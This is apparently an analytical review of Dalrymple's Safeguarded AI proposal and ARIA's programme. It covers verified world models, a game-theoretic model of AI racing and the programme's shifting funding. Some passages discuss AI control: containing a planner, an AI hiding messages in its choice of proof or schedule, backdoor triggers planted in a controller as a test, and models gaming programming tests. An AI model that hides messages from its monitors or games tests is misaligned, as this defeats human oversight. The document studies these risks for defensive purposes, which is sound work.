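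The best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that many uses need only a narrow model. Dalrymple asks for a model of the "task-relevant aspects" of the world. The grid's specification can refer to hours without power, and the hospital's to doses on the shelf, although people ultimately care about health. These quantities can stand in for health because they are easy to measure and the controller affects people mainly through them. An unfamiliar DNA sequence has no such stand-in, since it could affect the body in ways nobody has thought to measure.

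Hatfield-Dodds also argues that, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, people would do better to list the outcomes they fear and examine directly whether each could happen. That advice is sound, and it works well alongside a proof. ARIA requires its security teams to state whom they are defending against, what they assume and what they leave out. A proof then covers every case within those limits, which a person checking a list can't do.

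Hatfield-Dodds also objects that explicit, verified software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. That is probably true of conversation or image recognition. But security software usually competes with other software rather than machine learning, and verified code can be only modestly slower. Code compiled with the version of CompCert that Fisher and colleagues discuss ran 7% to 12% slower than code from a standard compiler at common settings.

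Restricting people to verified tools wouldn't keep AI agents out either, in Hatfield-Dodds's view, because a simple loop that repeatedly queries a tool for the next action turns it into an agent. One target in ARIA's call allows for such agents. Programmers would build a runtime that gives each AI agent unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and connections it may use, and prove that the agent can't reach anything else. They would assume that an attacker may already control the agent. Another target would force every output of an AI system through a series of checks and prove that no route avoids them. It wouldn't prove that the checks recognise harm, which is often harder to specify than access.

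### Which domains qualify

Formal models and checkable specifications are already possible for security software, particularly programs that read messages from untrusted sources, control access or isolate other programs from each other. ARIA is funding eight such projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Specifications of this kind are also possible for DNA screening against a fixed list, because the claim to be checked is about software.

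Electricity dispatch and pharmaceutical supply are the best next candidates because both have hard physical limits, measurable failures and an existing system to fall back on. Their weak point is the controller, since it is still difficult to prove properties of large neural networks. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann places both after distributed software, hardware and embedded devices. She leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027.

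Formal specifications might cover some aspects of clinical trials and household robots. A proof can show that a trial design would declare a useless drug effective at most 5% of the time, but not that the drug is safe. Engineers could prove that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed near a person, but that wouldn't rule out the robot leaving a pan on a hot stove.

Ammann suggests checking whether models of epidemics, the climate and the economy are consistent instead of whether they are correct. Software might detect, for instance, that a hospital model and a transport model use different population figures for the same city. Fixing the mismatch would improve the advice a government gets, but it wouldn't justify letting an AI make the decision.

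Nobody can prove that an unfamiliar organism is harmless or that a superhuman design contains no hidden purpose. More computing power alone wouldn't help, because the science needed to assess the organism is missing, and nobody has specified what a checker should look for in the design.

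## Verified, bounded AI as a way out of the acute risk period

Verifying a grid controller or a firewall doesn't stop someone elsewhere from building a dangerous AI. Dalrymple's larger aim was for a coalition of governments and developers to counter that danger. They would hold back from unconstrained AI for some years, use verified systems to make the world harder to attack, and lift the restrictions once that was safe.

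### The strategy as an argument

The 2022 post and the 2024 thesis together give roughly this argument:

1. Someone will soon be able to build an AI that could cause a global catastrophe, and nothing reliably prevents it.
2. Developers can get useful work from very capable AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
3. A sufficiently powerful coalition adopts this method, and nobody outside it deploys an unsafe superhuman AI first.
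4. In less than 15 years, the coalition's systems reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level.
5. Until then, those systems deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, which gives members a reason to stay.
6. People use the time to find a fuller solution, so that they can trust AI without these restrictions.

If all six premises hold, humanity gets through the acute risk period at the cost of some delay to AI's benefits.

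Dalrymple has been less clear about the fuller solution than about the rest. In his thesis, he expects good enough defences alone to make it safe to release superhuman AI agents. But in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he distinguishes a middle period, when people could still contain the most capable AI if they tried, from an endgame in which they couldn't. An AI in the endgame would have to behave well in every situation. Defences from the middle period might not hold against it, so the strategy seems to need the fuller solution.

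It is also unclear who would find it. In a comment under the post by Kolly and Segerie, Greenblatt notes that the plan has no safe way to automate safety research, and concludes that the restricted world must be meant as a stable end state, though Dalrymple calls it a stopgap. If Greenblatt is right about automation, people would have to do most of the research themselves, helped only by AI systems weak enough to use without a proof.

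### What the system would have to do

There is little detail in the sources on how verified AI would end the acute risk period. Davidad's 2022 post mentions "planetary-scale infrastructure" in a footnote, and a reply under it refers to a defensive AI directed against AGI, but neither explains what the infrastructure is. Kolly and Segerie leave the choice to the stakeholders and give nanobots everywhere and a very persuasive chatbot as examples.

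The podcast gives more specific examples. Verified AI could design factories that make pathogen monitors for every airliner in the world, and produce software and hardware without exploitable bugs. These are sensible defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, and they would be useful even if the rest of the strategy failed.

They cover only some of the dangers that Dalrymple has listed. *AI Neorealism*, the December 2022 post in which he posed the question about ending the acute risk period, includes three that an airliner's pathogen monitor would not address. AI systems could gradually buy nearly all means of production through individually innocent transactions, persuade people to adopt the AI's goals, or make attack so much easier than defence that armies strike first.

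The system also has to make a large change in the world while following rules meant to keep its effects small. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes capping the score for success at, for example, a 98% chance of achieving the task, so that the AI gains nothing by seizing more power to reach 99.9%. The score would also fall as the world diverged from what would have happened without powerful AI. A grid controller can satisfy this second rule fairly easily. But a project that prevents anyone from launching a rogue AI changes what every government and company can do, and somebody has to decide which of those changes the rule should ignore.

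The same list calls for near-universal limits on computing power, and for monitoring to enforce them, because someone else might deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. Governments that managed this would already have removed much of the risk before switching on the verified system. The coalition therefore has to start with much of the control that the strategy is supposed to deliver. The plan isn't circular, though, because the limits may work for ten years but not for fifty, and the verified system could build defences that last longer.

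### A game with two equilibria

An appendix to the 2024 thesis models the decision to wait. Two players, such as two companies or two governments, each choose between "safe design" and "mainstream" AI. Dalrymple assumes the following:

- An accident has a probability of 0.6% with safe design and 50% with mainstream AI. It is worth 0 to both players.
- A player who wins the race with mainstream AI and has no accident gets 1. The loser keeps a fraction β of that, set at 10%.
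- If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A player who chooses safe design alone has a 5% chance.
- Safe design shares its benefits, so the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner.
- Players discount the future at 5.33% a year, the US central bank's main interest rate when Dalrymple wrote the thesis.

Safe design reduces AI's returns only during an initial period of T years, when it delivers a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would. After that the restrictions end and players get the full value. The fraction of the total value that they keep is

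α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ = 1/1.0533 is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes a wait of ten years and returns of 16.9% in the meantime. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, the years after the wait account for 59.5% of the total value, and the ten years themselves for 40.5%. Players keep all of the former and 16.9% of the latter:

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

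The four payoffs follow:

- Both choose safe design: 0.994 × 0.66 ≈ 0.66
- Neither does: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28
- A lone defector, who chooses mainstream AI against a safe rival: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.51
- A lone cooperator, who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival: 0.05 × 0.66 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

| Own choice | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
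|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. If both choose safe design, switching would lower a player's payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream AI, switching would lower it from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

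Choosing safe design gains a player 0.15 if the other player does the same and loses 0.20 if not. It is therefore the better choice when the chance that the other will choose safe design is above 0.20/(0.15 + 0.20), or about 57%. A player who puts that chance at 50% should race, even though both would do far better by waiting.

With more than two players, confidence is harder to reach. Suppose a developer has six rivals, and any one of them can spoil the agreement by racing. If each is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all six wait is 53%, which isn't enough.

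The agreement could become more stable with time. With five years of the wait left, players would keep 81% of the remaining value, and the confidence they need would fall to about 40%. But the agreement would not become more stable this way if the end date kept slipping and the project stayed ten years from completion.

### Would the thesis's minimum be enough?

Dalrymple's thesis gives looser limits for the strategy as a whole: a wait of less than 15 years and more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value. It doesn't include the payoffs at those limits, but they can be calculated from its formulas. With T = 15, α₀ = 5%, and everything else unchanged, players keep 48.6% of the value. Each player gets 0.481 if both choose safe design, while a lone defector gets 0.499.

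Defection therefore yields slightly more than cooperation, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Safe design would have to deliver at least 8.6% of unconstrained returns during a 15-year wait to restore it. At 5%, the wait could last at most about 14 years. The thesis's two limits are therefore not quite enough to sustain cooperation when both are at their extremes, though the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the other parameters.

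The first and third rows of the next table use points from the revised thesis's chart, which show how the technology is perceived now and how it would be perceived after a successful programme. The last two columns follow from the thesis's formulas.

| Wait and interim value | Both choose safe design | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 15 years, 5% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 13 years, 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
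| 10 years, 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 |

If neither player chooses safe design, each gets 0.28 in every row. People who expect a 30-year wait would therefore rather race together than wait together, which is called a deadlock. At 15 years and 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both would be better off if both waited, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. The bottom two rows are stag hunts. The programme's strategic purpose was to convince governments and companies that they are in a stag hunt instead of a deadlock.

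The length of the wait matters much more than the interim value. By the same formulas, cooperation would remain an equilibrium for about 13 years even if safe design delivered nothing. This seems to conflict with Dalrymple's claim in the podcast that giving up the benefits entirely isn't an equilibrium, whereas restricting AI to tasks covering 15% of the economy could be. In his model, interim value is important only for waits near the model's upper limit.

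The interim value probably matters more in practice than the model implies, because few executives or ministers plan for benefits that begin in ten years. If players count only the value they get during the ten-year wait, α is 0.169 and both get 0.17 from safe design, which returns them to deadlock. The discount rate also matters. If players get 5% of the value in the meantime, cooperation can last 14 years at a discount rate of 5.33%, about 74 years at 1%, and less than eight years at 10%.

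### What else the game depends on

Dalrymple picks the 50% risk of an accident as the least confident position between certain safety and certain disaster, not as an estimate, and shows that the structure of the game changes with this number. With a ten-year wait and the original discount rate, his formulas show that below about 34%, a lone defector does better than a cooperator, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 93%, safe design is the better choice whatever the other player does.

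A player who thinks the risk is 30% will therefore defect, even if the other is sure of disaster. Disagreement about the danger creates the same difficulty for bargaining inside the coalition. A proof about a power grid wouldn't settle that disagreement, because proving that a safe design works doesn't show that mainstream AI fails.

The model also understates the case for waiting by assigning a value of 0 both to an accident and to a world that never benefits from advanced AI. People who value their lives would not consider these equally bad. If life without advanced AI is worth half as much as the best outcome, then at the thesis's limits of 15 years and 5%, mutual safe design is worth 0.73 and lone defection 0.51. Cooperation would be an equilibrium again even if life without advanced AI were worth only 4% of the best outcome.

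*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models the race but reaches a different conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hit every player, so the harm cancels out when they decide whether to move first, and fear that a rival will get there first becomes their main motive. Something similar happens in Dalrymple's game once the other player races. The chance of an accident is then about 48% if a player holds back and 50% if they race too, so holding back gives up the prize for very little extra safety. Unlike the players in the 2025 model, Dalrymple's can remove most of the risk if both choose safe design.

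The risk of disaster can also turn a deadlock into a dilemma, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows with a repeated game. Two players who always develop safely earn 59 each. Two who never do would earn 68 each without the risk, but each may lose everything as risk accumulates. Once the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%, both would do better by always developing safely, although the unsafe move still looks better in every round.

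*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma framing. It argues that racing is a bad choice even for a selfish player, because it increases several kinds of risk, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than people think. The paper also cautions against putting much weight on the numbers in its tables beyond their order, and the same caution applies to Dalrymple's 0.66 and 0.51.

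His formulas do suggest one useful intervention, which is to slow defectors through monitoring and limits on chips. A lone cooperator has only a 5% chance of winning, which is why trusting the wrong rival is so dangerous. If these measures raised that chance to about 37%, safe design would be the better choice whatever the other player did. Under the thesis's plans, the programme's software would also become a worldwide assurance mechanism, through which each party could check certificates from the others' AI systems. These checks would help parties reach the 57% confidence that cooperation requires, but they can't reveal a system that a defector runs in secret.

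### Does the plan avoid the hard problem?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made an influential objection to Drexler's related idea of dividing AI into services. He argued that either none of the services has enough general intelligence to do anything important, or one of them has enough to raise the whole alignment problem again. He concluded that such plans avoid the central problem instead of solving it.

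Dalrymple replies that the planner is the part of his architecture with "enough AGI", and that formal specifications and model checking direct it toward the right objective. He accepts that his proposal bypasses the central problem if that problem is to build something humanity could defer to forever.

A commenter replied that this sets the bar too high. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that gains new understanding in whatever fields an impressive real-world task requires, without killing anyone, and considered deferring to it forever a separate matter. Dalrymple responded that the large effects would come from engineering, which the checker can test against the specification.

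That is a good answer for tasks like the grid, where the engineering may be ingenious but the physics is known. It is a weaker answer for ending the acute risk period, because nobody has described a task that would do this, and until someone does, it is hard to know whether existing science is enough to plan it.

The planner is also dangerous while it is still working, so the proposal needs containment as well as proof. In the podcast, Dalrymple describes running the AI on verified hardware and a verified operating system that limit what information gets in or out. People give it a formal problem that has only one best solution, and software inside the container checks a proof that the answer is correct and unique. Only the answer is released, without the proof, because a valid proof can be written in many ways and the AI could hide a message in its choice.

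Uniqueness matters for the same reason. If a million grid schedules were equally cheap, the AI could send about 20 bits of information by choosing one of them, which is a small leak. A neural network that controls the grid could carry far more, because it may have millions of parameters and many different settings would work equally well. *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests limiting and penalising the complexity of the AI's output, though this could also reduce performance.

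Soares, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, doubts that Dalrymple's technical hopes will work out, but credits him with having a plan that might be feasible if they did.

### The cost of waiting

Kolly and Segerie's main criticisms concern the plan's demands and timing. They expected that major labs would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, possibly longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. The thesis, published ten months later, allows for a period of up to 15 years in which superhuman AI works only inside systems with guarantees. Greenblatt doubts that the burden would be politically acceptable even if every technical part succeeded.

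By a rough calculation, reaching even 5% would take much more than savings on balancing Britain's electricity grid. Dalrymple says in the podcast that balancing costs about £3 billion a year. Suppose unconstrained AI would add 10%, or £300 billion, to Britain's roughly £3 trillion economy in its first year. Five per cent of that gain is £15 billion, five times the entire balancing bill. Verified systems would therefore have to succeed in many industries, most of which are harder to model and to specify precisely than the grid.

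In *AI Neorealism*, Dalrymple is optimistic that governments and companies could negotiate to adopt a good enough strategy, even if it wasn't fully competitive. His game gives this some support, since players may accept a large loss for a few years to avoid an even chance of disaster. But each player will do so only if they expect the others to do the same.

Timing is an equally serious difficulty, because the coalition needs AI that is already nearly general to write the world model. Kolly and Segerie thought such an AI would be beyond the level needed to publish at leading machine-learning conferences, the level at which they thought AI could begin improving itself. The tools for the safe path would thus arrive at about the same time as the danger, and developers would have to hold back just when racing looked most rewarding. Kolly and Segerie considered AI that helps with alignment research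 easier to achieve, so they thought OpenAI's plan at the time, which relied on such AI, might be more realistic.

On the podcast, Dalrymple's median guess was that the middle period would last six or seven years without an agreement, assuming that effective computing power grows tenfold every year. This is shorter than the ten-year wait in his game, so the coalition would have to slow the most capable systems considerably, as well as use them carefully.

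### The 2023 roadmap and the position in late 2026

The roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published in April 2023 had four stages:

| Stage | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Early research and small prototypes | Third quarter of 2023 |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
| Labs jointly commit to investing more in the architecture | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 |
| An international consortium builds it | 2029 |

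The roadmap calls the labs' commitment "the critical thing". To win it, supporters would need a position paper signed by famous researchers, introductions to chief executives and a clear request. ARIA, a government agency, has since funded the work, and well-known scientists have signed a joint paper. Both may help to persuade the labs, but neither commits a lab to anything, so a reviewer who cited them under the post about two years later was too generous in considering this stage almost complete. The reviewer also called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected and thought the plan probably wouldn't happen in time.

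ARIA's early plans for foreign collaboration were modest as well. The revised thesis proposes joint workshops, research visits and shared working groups, particularly with countries whose citizens are exempt from Britain's security vetting for sensitive research. US citizens are exempt, but Chinese citizens aren't, and a coalition without China would lack one of the players whose choice matters most.

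*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) estimates that AI time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If horizons kept doubling at that rate until the start of 2029, they would reach about 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, before the consortium had built anything.

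This progress weakens the objection that the plan needs AI that doesn't exist, at least for writing code and proofs, but it strengthens the objection about waiting, because each doubling increases what a developer gives up by holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement on "pacing the frontier" by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who are concerned about the pace. Employees can pressure their companies, but they can't commit them to a joint agreement with rivals.

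On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The presidents of the United States and China also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary claimed that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military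 SI*, November 2026), but no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

None of these statements commits anyone to using superhuman AI only inside verified systems, sets a date for ending such a restriction, or specifies how much value each country would give up. They also do little to build the confidence needed for cooperation, since a government that intends to race can also promise human control. ARIA judged in 2026 that a global consensus on the verified path had become less likely. The independent checks in Britain's proposed compact come closest to what Dalrymple's game requires, provided they cover how developers use their most capable internal models as well as the products they release.

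## From the 2022 sketch to the ARIA programme of 2026

By the time ARIA judged a global consensus less likely, its programme had already moved well away from the proposal that inspired it. Dalrymple had described his December 2022 post as an early draft that was "probably worth the reader's time". Four years later, the programme has no machine-learning part, and it has a £59 million budget, a second director and an initial focus on cybersecurity.

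### From a blog post to a government programme

In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published an explanation of the plan, with a roadmap that called for small research projects by that autumn. A month later, Turan and colleagues proposed an open-source prototype, with most of the projects focused on agenda-setting and modelling. They considered parallel work on model checking, simulation and time-bounded training valuable but left it out, so the prototype wouldn't have tested the proofs, which are among the parts of the plan critics doubt most.

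Dalrymple became a programme director at ARIA the same year. The agency usually appoints directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Each director designs a programme and funds outside teams to carry it out.

In February 2024, davidad published the first version of his thesis. A month later he added a note to the old post calling it "largely outdated". He wrote that he had stopped using "OAA" as a proper noun, although he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.

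ARIA committed £59 million over four years and opened with a £3.5 million call, as described in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). In his thesis, Dalrymple gave each part of the programme a sceptical claim to disprove:

- Tooling: nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. The answer would be software that experts in, say, power grids could use to model their own systems without being mathematicians.
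- Machine learning: even with such a specification, training an AI that provably meets it wouldn't be economically competitive. The answer would be a simulated controller with proven limits that outperforms uncertified ones.
- Applications: even if such systems existed, nobody would use them. The answer would be an organisation that keeps one in production.

Dalrymple thought success with any one of these would make the programme valuable, and that success with all three would show a "viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

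### The idea without the architecture

In May 2024, Dalrymple published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Nora Ammann, who later took over the programme. Several of them had proposed their own ways to build AI with mathematical guarantees, and the paper describes what these proposals have in common.

A system belongs to the family if it has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and the guarantee can be as weak as an asymptotic one.

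This definition is far more general than the 2022 proposal. It doesn't matter how developers produced the AI, so a grid controller that engineers wrote by hand would qualify if it had the right guarantee. Under the definition, society should ideally set the acceptable risk by collective deliberation, but developers don't need a bargaining solver, policies that expire, or a central planner that issues tasks to smaller systems.

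The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The grid examples below are illustrations:

| Level | World model | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A controller imitates old dispatch records |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | A neural network predicts the frequency |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | AI proposes many accounts of how inverters fail, and engineers check that it takes the known ones seriously |
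| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Engineers approve every equation |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physical law | A cable's temperature equation comes with a proven margin of error |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | The controller never sends a command above 10 megawatts |

In the 2022 post, Dalrymple asked for a model that people understand as well as they understand existing science, which is close to level 3. In the revised 2024 thesis, he aimed for levels 2 to 4. This weakens the original demand because level 2 includes models that nobody has fully audited. However, he still required teams of people to audit whatever serves as the root of trust.

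Level 2 accommodated Bengio's research. He proposed training a neural network to estimate P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D. People could improve the estimate by training the network for longer, including after deployment. For a new inverter, the network might give 80% to the theory that faults are independent and 20% to the theory that they share a cause. A credal set would include both theories without percentages. Bengio's version allows less cautious decisions, but its guarantee depends on the percentages being about right.

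In August 2024, Bengio became the programme's Scientific Director (ARIA, *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*, 2024). He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning. ARIA planned for him and Dalrymple to support the organisation that would do the programme's machine learning.

### Where the money went

ARIA funded the work through separate calls:

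| Part | Sum offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million | 22 projects, of which seven have closed |
| Software platform and interfaces | £14.2 million | ARIA expected to fund three to six teams |
| Sociotechnical research | £3.4 million | Six teams |
| Machine learning | £18 million | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Physical applications | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million | Nine teams in the first phase, and no second phase |
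| Cybersecurity | £20 million | Eight projects with £22 million |

The sums for the surviving calls, plus the £18 million moved to tooling, total £66.5 million. This is £7.5 million more than the £59 million budget, so either less was paid out under some calls than was offered or money came from elsewhere.

The machine-learning call offered the largest single award in the original plan. A non-profit organisation in Britain would have adapted frontier models to write world models, reason consistently about them, produce safety guarantees, and train policies that a checker could verify. For the grid, it would have supplied the methods for training the controller.

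Dalrymple wanted it to work in secret, because its results "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as prevent accidents. A diverse board would decide what to release, and its only mission would be to ensure that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks.

ARIA published the call for the preliminary phase in April 2025. This phase would fund up to five teams to develop full proposals over three and a half months. The call for the main phase followed in June.

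### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements confirmed the trend. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon gain many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop.

Applications were about to close when Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he agreed, and so did the chief executive.

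The £18 million went to tooling, the scope of which also widened. The tooling had been meant mainly for controllers of physical systems such as grids, but would now also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and less formal knowledge.

Dalrymple also expected the tools to improve AI models. Companies need difficult tasks to train their models on, but a model can often cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without working properly. A proof checker is harder to cheat because the proof has to cover every case. Companies could train models on the programme's open-source tools, which would make the models better at using them.

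His forecast has held up well for three of the four jobs. In Epoch AI's tests, a model rebuilt large programs, a skill needed to write world models. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are even stronger evidence that commercial models can reason formally and produce guarantees without an £18 million British project.

The forecast is less convincing for training policies. A better commercial model can help write the training software, but this doesn't make a neural network with millions of parameters easier to verify. Somebody still has to find out how much performance a grid controller loses when developers train it to be verifiable. Measuring that loss would have been one of the cancelled organisation's main tasks.

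ARIA also lost the board that would have controlled releases. Dalrymple had always planned to make the tools public, so offering them to AI companies is consistent with his plan. But he had planned to keep the most powerful systems that used the tools in one secure organisation with a public mission, and those systems now belong to companies that ARIA doesn't control.

### From physical systems to cybersecurity

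Early in 2026, ARIA dropped the second phase of physical applications, partly because faster AI progress had disproved an assumption behind the gatekeeper.

Dalrymple had thought developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A grid operator might then have had no direct access to the strongest models, and would instead have submitted a world model and a specification and received a certified controller. ARIA wanted to show that this way of delivering AI was much safer than a general-purpose chat service.

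But companies have released very capable models to the public. That made security software more urgent, since a gatekeeper can protect the grid from its own controller but not from someone who uses one of those models to attack it.

In April 2026, ARIA announced that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years. Ammann had worked on it since before its launch, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor. ARIA described the change as a normal result of its fixed terms, which it uses to bring in new people and make directors act quickly. The timing fits a three-year appointment, so the handover alone is not evidence that the programme was in trouble.

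In a new thesis published in May 2026, Ammann wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme would focus on societal resilience instead. This means using AI to build software, hardware and infrastructure that are harder to attack or less likely to fail.

Resilience depends less on other countries' cooperation than a gatekeeper does. A gatekeeper protects the world from a reckless developer only if that developer agrees to use it, while a verified firewall protects a British substation even if no one else adopts one. Resilience therefore avoids the coordination problem in Dalrymple's game, but it does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

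In 2024, Dalrymple had already hoped to combine a scientific consensus with "large-scale civilisational resilience". Ammann kept the goal of resilience but replaced the hope for consensus with a more modest one, that working examples would gradually change what researchers, engineers and regulators think is possible.

ARIA has continued to fund security work since then. It has selected eight projects, and it accepts proposals for further teams and reviews them every quarter. It offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. By early December, it hadn't set the next deadline, and it reserved the right to make no awards in a given round.

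### What survived from the original proposal

The table compares the wording of the 2022 post, the revised 2024 thesis and the 2026 thesis:

| Component | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | "accurately enough to end the acute risk period" | "the task-relevant aspects of the real world" | "a common substrate for hybrid, compositional modelling" | Narrowed from the world to particular tasks |
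| Credal sets | "a conservative extension of Bayesian probability theory" | "both probabilistic (Bayesian) uncertainty and nondeterministic (Knightian) uncertainty" | "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" | Kept as an aim |
| Specification | "high probability of existential safety" | "harm that might be caused from within the system itself" | "an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome" | Narrowed to the harms of one system |
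| Bargaining solver | "selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution" | "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions" | "quantitative bargaining solutions for aggregating such preferences" | Moved to social research |
| Training loop | "find policies that perform well on various weightings" | "a variant of a deep reinforcement learning training loop" | "we cancelled TA2" (the machine-learning part) | Dropped as a funded part |
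| Certificates | "certified branch-and-bound algorithm accelerated by AI heuristics" | "proof certificates which can be produced by a frontier model itself" | "treat certificates as first-class citizens" | Kept and extended |
| Time limits | "time-bounded such that high-performing agents avoid lock-in" | "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees" | No requirement | Narrowed, then dropped |
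| Top-level policy | "would operate at a high level of abstraction" | "general-purpose methods to train special-purpose policies" | "main controller, runtime monitor, and backup controller" | Dropped in favour of separate controllers |
| Ending the acute risk period | "helps us ethically end the acute risk period" | "defending humanity against potential future rogue AIs" | "accelerating improvements to societal resilience instead" | Narrowed to resilience |

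The parts of the 2022 sketch that make and check formal claims survived best, partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. A proof checker, for example, works equally well on proofs about a firewall and proofs about a plan to rebuild the world's infrastructure.

Credal sets survive mainly in plans, such as Ammann's for the modelling language, and the security projects will hardly test them. The code and the processor's rules usually determine what a program does with a given input, so its developers rarely need to describe a probability that nobody knows. A power grid with new inverters and uncertain storms would be a much better test. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks as closed both Kosoy's project, which is the one most closely connected with the original theory, and a University of Edinburgh project on the "core representation" for the whole programme. Theory grants were always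 temporary, so this doesn't mean either project failed.

A finite-horizon guarantee covers what a controller does during a set period, such as a week. The 2022 proposal also required the controller to stop when that period ended, but the 2024 wording dropped this requirement. A grid controller with a one-week guarantee could therefore keep running on day 8 without violating its certificate, because the certificate would no longer apply. The change matters little for a firewall, which earns no reward for staying on, but it would matter again if the programme returned to powerful learned controllers.

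Dropping the top-level policy removed the most dangerous component, the planner that would have pursued large goals by giving tasks to other systems. The planner would also have ended the acute risk period, and no other part of the current programme has that role.

### The missing prototypes

Around the start of 2025, Segerie reviewed progress on the four early projects in the 2023 roadmap. ARIA had hired a large team of mathematicians to work on the modelling language. Language models could already more or less write models in PRISM, and he expected further progress without special effort. But the AI adviser for proof search and the "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" game still didn't exist.

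Segerie argued that if the game was simple to build, someone should have built it by then, and it would have helped people understand the plan, but that if it was hard, people needed to know that. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending similar research to policymakers.

Ryan Greenblatt similarly complained that most of the technical work he knew of was on mathematical foundations, such as category theory. He would have started with minimal prototypes aimed at the main disagreements. He expected them to fail and thought it better to find out early. Supporters who expected success had just as much reason to build them, because a working prototype would surprise many critics.

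The mathematics of a universal modelling language may be necessary for a system that combines epidemics, power grids and household robots, but a small demonstration doesn't need it. A team could model a dozen batteries on a power grid, give the storm rate as a range, and train a small neural network to control the batteries. They could then hide a harmful trigger in a copy of the network. The prototype would succeed if the checker accepted the useful controller and rejected the altered one. The team would also measure how much performance they gave up to get the proof.

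A commenter guessed that Dalrymple's team was skipping video games and going straight to physical systems. According to a later report in the same discussion, ARIA had suggested in a new call trying the gatekeeper in a video game. No public version seems to have followed.

Some parts of the architecture have appeared since Segerie's review, including Capucci and Myers's method for combining certificates, the sociotechnical teams' ways of finding policies that stakeholders accept, and Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent. Nobody has joined the parts into one system.

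In 2024, Dalrymple promised to demonstrate a learned controller that has a proof about a physical system and outperforms existing operations, in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's programme page reports no such controller.

ARIA planned 27 months of work on the software platform and 30 months on its interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether to continue. Even if the interface teams started in mid-2025, they would finish only when the whole programme ends in December 2027, so application teams can't wait for the finished toolkit.

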